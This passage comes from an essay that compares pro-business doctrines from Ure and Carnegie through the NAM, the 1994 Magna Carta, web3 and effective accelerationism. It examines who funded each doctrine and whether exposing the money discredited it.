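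Karpf's best point is that Andreessen presents himself as a rebel although optimists like him have been rich, admired and lightly regulated for most of that time. Karpf is less convincing when he lists the optimists' failures. He holds them partly responsible for inequality, which has many causes, and gives them no credit for correctly predicting that the internet would become enormously useful. Even if Andreessen has learned nothing, that isn't evidence of marketing, because someone who sincerely believed in technology and kept getting rich from it would have had little reason to reconsider.

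### Crypto and web3

Karpf's most specific charge concerns cryptocurrency. From about 2020, a16z and other investors promoted "web3", a future internet in which digital tokens would give users ownership of the services they use. Chris Dixon, who runs a16z's crypto funds, argued in essays and in his book *Read Write Own* (2024) that people could read in the first era of the internet, could also publish in the second, and would own in the third. Like Toffler, Dixon described three stages of history and told his readers they were about to enter the third.

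Supporters of web3 were open about who funded it. Andreessen Horowitz raised $2.2 billion for a crypto fund in 2021 and $4.5 billion for another in 2022. It led investment rounds in the companies behind Axie Infinity, a game whose players earned tokens, and the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of cartoon ape NFTs. Many Axie players lived in the Philippines and hoped to make a living from the game. Their earnings depended largely on new players buying in, and the game's reward token lost more than 95% of its value within about a year. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that roughly three quarters of people who had downloaded a crypto trading app since 2015 had probably lost money on bitcoin.

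Karpf assumes that a16z's early investments in these two companies "likely paid off handsomely". That is doubtful for the Bored Apes, because the firm invested in March 2022, close to the peak of the market. The Wall Street Journal reported that a16z's main crypto fund lost about 40% of its value in the first half of 2022. The firm kept backing crypto companies through the slump, which is some evidence of conviction, but most of the money belonged to outside investors who were paying the firm a fee to invest it.

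Some technologists also doubted that web3 would give users ownership. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, wrote in December 2021 that venture capitalists and their investors would own web3, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Dorsey strongly supported bitcoin, so he was not a neutral critic. But firms like a16z did buy large numbers of tokens early and cheaply, and in many projects tokens come with voting rights.

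The crypto industry wanted the government to stop treating most tokens as securities, such as company shares, and to write new rules for them. It spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, mainly through the group Fairshake, to which a16z gave more than $40 million. About $40 million went towards defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, who lost. In 2025 the securities regulator dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase, in which a16z had invested. Congress also passed a law that year on stablecoins, tokens whose issuers usually promise to keep them worth a dollar. The industry won these changes after the excitement about web3 and its philosophy had largely passed.

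### The cases side by side

| Case | Who wrote it | Who paid | Law it relied on | Wanted from government | Obtained | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ure, 1835 | A chemist who toured the mills | His publisher; no known payment from mill owners | Machines steadily replace skilled labour | Fewer limits on factory work | Little; Parliament tightened the law | Probably sincere; too blunt for a publicist |
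| Spencer and Carnegie, 1860s to 1900s | A philosopher and a steelmaker | Subscribers and admirers; Carnegie needed no sponsor | Evolution and competition | Little interference; Carnegie also wanted tariffs and estate taxes | Tariffs; an estate tax; a disputed influence on courts | Strong evidence for both, but Carnegie was inconsistent in business |
| NAM, from 1934 | Hired publicists | Member companies | Political freedom cannot survive without free enterprise | Weaker unions and less of the New Deal | Little until the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 | Some leaders sincere; writers unknown |
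| Magna Carta, 1994 | Four named authors, perhaps with a staff writer | A think tank with telecommunications and other corporate donors | Three waves of history | Deregulated telecommunications and clear property rights | Part of it in 1996, mostly through bargaining | Strong evidence for Toffler and Gilder |
| Web3, about 2020 to 2024 | Programmers and investors, including Dixon | a16z and crypto companies | Three eras of the internet | New rules for tokens and fewer lawsuits | Dropped cases and a stablecoin law in 2025 | Mixed; a16z kept investing, but mostly other people's money |
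| E/acc, from 2022 | Jezos and bayeslord, under pseudonyms | No known central funder | Thermodynamics and techno-capital | No central control of AI | Looser federal rules in 2025, with lobbying and an election as likelier causes | Fairly good evidence for Verdon, less for investors |

The laws in the table contradict one another. Dyson and colleagues opened with "the overthrow of matter" and looked forward to a society no longer obsessed with energy, whereas Verdon measures a civilisation by the energy it captures. Spencer hoped for an equilibrium, which in thermodynamics means death. Yet they all concluded that government should mostly leave industry alone, so they probably did not derive that conclusion from their laws.

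Ideologies listed because they favoured industry will naturally agree about policy, so their agreement proves little by itself. Other people drew opposite lessons from the same laws, which are general enough to support almost any policy. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that evolution rewards cooperation, and the American sociologist Lester Ward used evolution to argue for more government planning.

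All of these groups wanted the state to act in some way. Mill owners relied on soldiers to protect their machines, and Carnegie and the manufacturers wanted tariffs. Crypto companies asked for a new statute, and Verdon's company signed a letter of intent for public money. Most people who favour free markets also want police, courts and property law, so asking for those is not evidence of motive. Tariffs and subsidies are harder to reconcile with free-market doctrine, which suggests that business interests determined at least some of the exceptions.

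### What is new in effective accelerationism

E/acc's pseudonymous beginning has a precedent in crypto. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of bitcoin in 2008 and has never come forward. Verdon wrote under a pseudonym, while the manufacturers of the 1930s often left their association's name off material it had paid for. In both cases, readers could not see that the writer or sponsor had a business interest.

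Effective accelerationism's lack of any known central funding is newer, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it would once have been. In 1937, reaching the whole country cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Verdon could do it from his phone, and investors with large audiences could help him for free by repeating what he wrote. A modern movement can therefore be very useful to business even if nobody pays for it.

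E/acc memes resemble the slogans that the manufacturers' association chose for its billboards, but nobody controls the memes. Anyone can alter one and pass it on, often as a joke, so it is hard to tell which ideas a supporter accepts.

The earlier writers all promised that people would benefit. Ure expected machines to replace workers, but he never suggested that they should replace humanity. Carnegie justified competition as good for the race, and Dyson and colleagues promised individuals more freedom. E/acc, by contrast, aims to spread through the universe human consciousness "or whatever replaces that consciousness", according to the critic Benjamin Noys in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025). The roboticist Hans Moravec had already welcomed machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). But no earlier doctrine promoted by business leaders had included the idea so openly, and even in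 the case of e/acc, Andreessen left it out.

Noys, who says he coined the term "accelerationism", compares the wider movement to Italian Futurism, an art movement that worshipped speed and machines. Karpf thinks Andreessen's lines about the romance of industry echo the 1909 Futurist manifesto, and points out that its author, F. T. Marinetti, later helped write the Fascist manifesto. But a shared style is poor evidence of shared politics, and Noys himself mentions that Russia had left-wing Futurists.

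### Whether exposing the money discredited anyone

Revealing who funded the five earlier doctrines does not seem to have discredited any of them by itself. Ure had no known sponsor, and the source of Carnegie's money was well known. In 1939 the Senate committee reported that the manufacturers' association had concealed its part in much of its propaganda. The association still spent about $3 million fighting price controls in 1946 and won the Taft-Hartley Act a year later.

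Journalists exposed the Progress and Freedom Foundation's donors within months of the manifesto. The foundation had not hidden its own role, and a magazine that reprinted the text that autumn as *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (1994) named it as the sponsor in a note. Time's *Newt Inc* described growing scrutiny of the donations and of favours Gingrich had done for companies. In 1997 the House reprimanded Gingrich and made him pay $300,000, in a case that involved the college course. But Congress had passed the Telecommunications Act by then, and the tax authorities later cleared the foundation.

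By 2006 the foundation had an annual budget of $3 million and was publishing its donors' names on its website, though not the amounts they gave. The Common Cause Education Fund's *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (2006) gave it credit for that but complained that the companies seemed to be getting what they paid for. The foundation closed in 2010. Its last president, Adam Thierer, criticised the government's order against Anthropic in 2026, although he disagreed with the company about regulation. He appears to have meant what he said, even though he had worked for a think tank with corporate donors.

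Crypto companies' political donations were public from the start, and the companies still won. Financial losses and the collapse of FTX damaged web3 far more than any list of donors did.

Oreskes and Conway describe one earlier campaign that exposure did hurt. In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association, which represented private power companies, paid professors and tried to change school textbooks to turn students against public ownership of electricity. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating in 1928 and published thousands of pages of evidence. The association dissolved in 1933, and two years later Congress passed a law to break up the largest electricity holding companies. But one of those companies had collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors, which gave voters a separate reason to be angry.
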